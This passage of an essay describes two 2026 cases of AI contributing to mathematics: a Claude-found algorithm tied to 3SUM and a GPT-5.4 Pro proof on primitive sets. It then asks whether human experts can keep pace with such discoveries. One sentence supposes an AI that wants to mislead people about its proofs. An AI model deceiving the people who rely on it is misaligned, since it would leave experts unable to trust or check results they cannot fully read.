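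All of the ingredients were decades old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried to skip unneeded work in this way, but with different algebraic identities, and had failed. Coppersmith's method uses an identity with the right structure, which Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The experts had lacked a fact that they could understand once somebody showed it to them.

Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September, and they finished their paper in early October. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one part of the argument with results that people had already proved, and found new consequences. They avoided specialist language so that more readers could follow. Their explanation was much shorter than the search that produced it, which ran to 16 million tokens and would take about a hundred working days to read at a normal speed.

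The new methods have no practical use yet. Even if each step took no longer than before, the saving for 3SUM would reach a factor of two only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The main gain was in understanding. To get it, Alman and Vassilevska Williams left out slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms that they had produced while working with Claude. They don't know whether other identities could replace Schönhage's or, if not, why.

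The other case concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. The size of such a set can be measured by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every member *a*. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that this total exceeds 1 by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the smallest member grows. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof.

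In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) turned the idea behind it into a general method. The method uses a weight called the von Mangoldt function, which is log *p* for any power of a prime *p* and zero for every other number. The weights of a number's divisors add up to its logarithm. For 12, the divisors with nonzero weight are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Dividing each weight by log 12 gives probabilities that add up to 1, which can be used for a random walk. From 12, the walk has a 44% chance of dividing by 3 and moving to 4, and a 28% chance each of moving to 6 or 3. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to no more than 1, which limits the size of the set.

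A student could follow this, but Alexeev and colleagues note that earlier researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. The method also settled another conjecture from 1966 and gave a short proof of a theorem that one of the team, Jared Lichtman, had spent four years proving. Lichtman compared the AI's idea to a chess opening that players had ignored out of taste and convention. Another member, Terence Tao, found more in the proof than the AI had pointed out. He said that the AI's paper had inadvertently revealed a closer link between the factors of whole numbers and random processes than anyone had made explicit.

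Both cases count against the fifth premise, at least for today's AI. But cases like these are the most likely to count against it, because experts write such papers about proofs they have managed to understand. Some proofs are much harder to read, such as the horrendous one that Tristan Buckmaster received and complained about. The experts also had help from AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to check details and improve their writing, but an AI that wanted to mislead people would be a far less useful teacher.

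### Chiang's story of scientists left behind

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined a worse outcome in a short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Enhanced people called metahumans now make all the discoveries and share them from brain to brain, which ordinary humans cannot do. Human scientists translate and interpret the metahumans' findings, or take apart metahuman devices to see how they work. The editor consoles them by pointing out that humans no smarter than they are invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

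The mathematicians of 2026 did much better than Chiang's scientists, since they improved on what they received and used it to prove new results. But people could end up in a similar position even if they could understand every discovery, because there might be too many to study. Two experts spent about a month on the result of one session with Claude. If an AI company ran a thousand equally successful sessions every month, it would need two thousand such experts to keep up.
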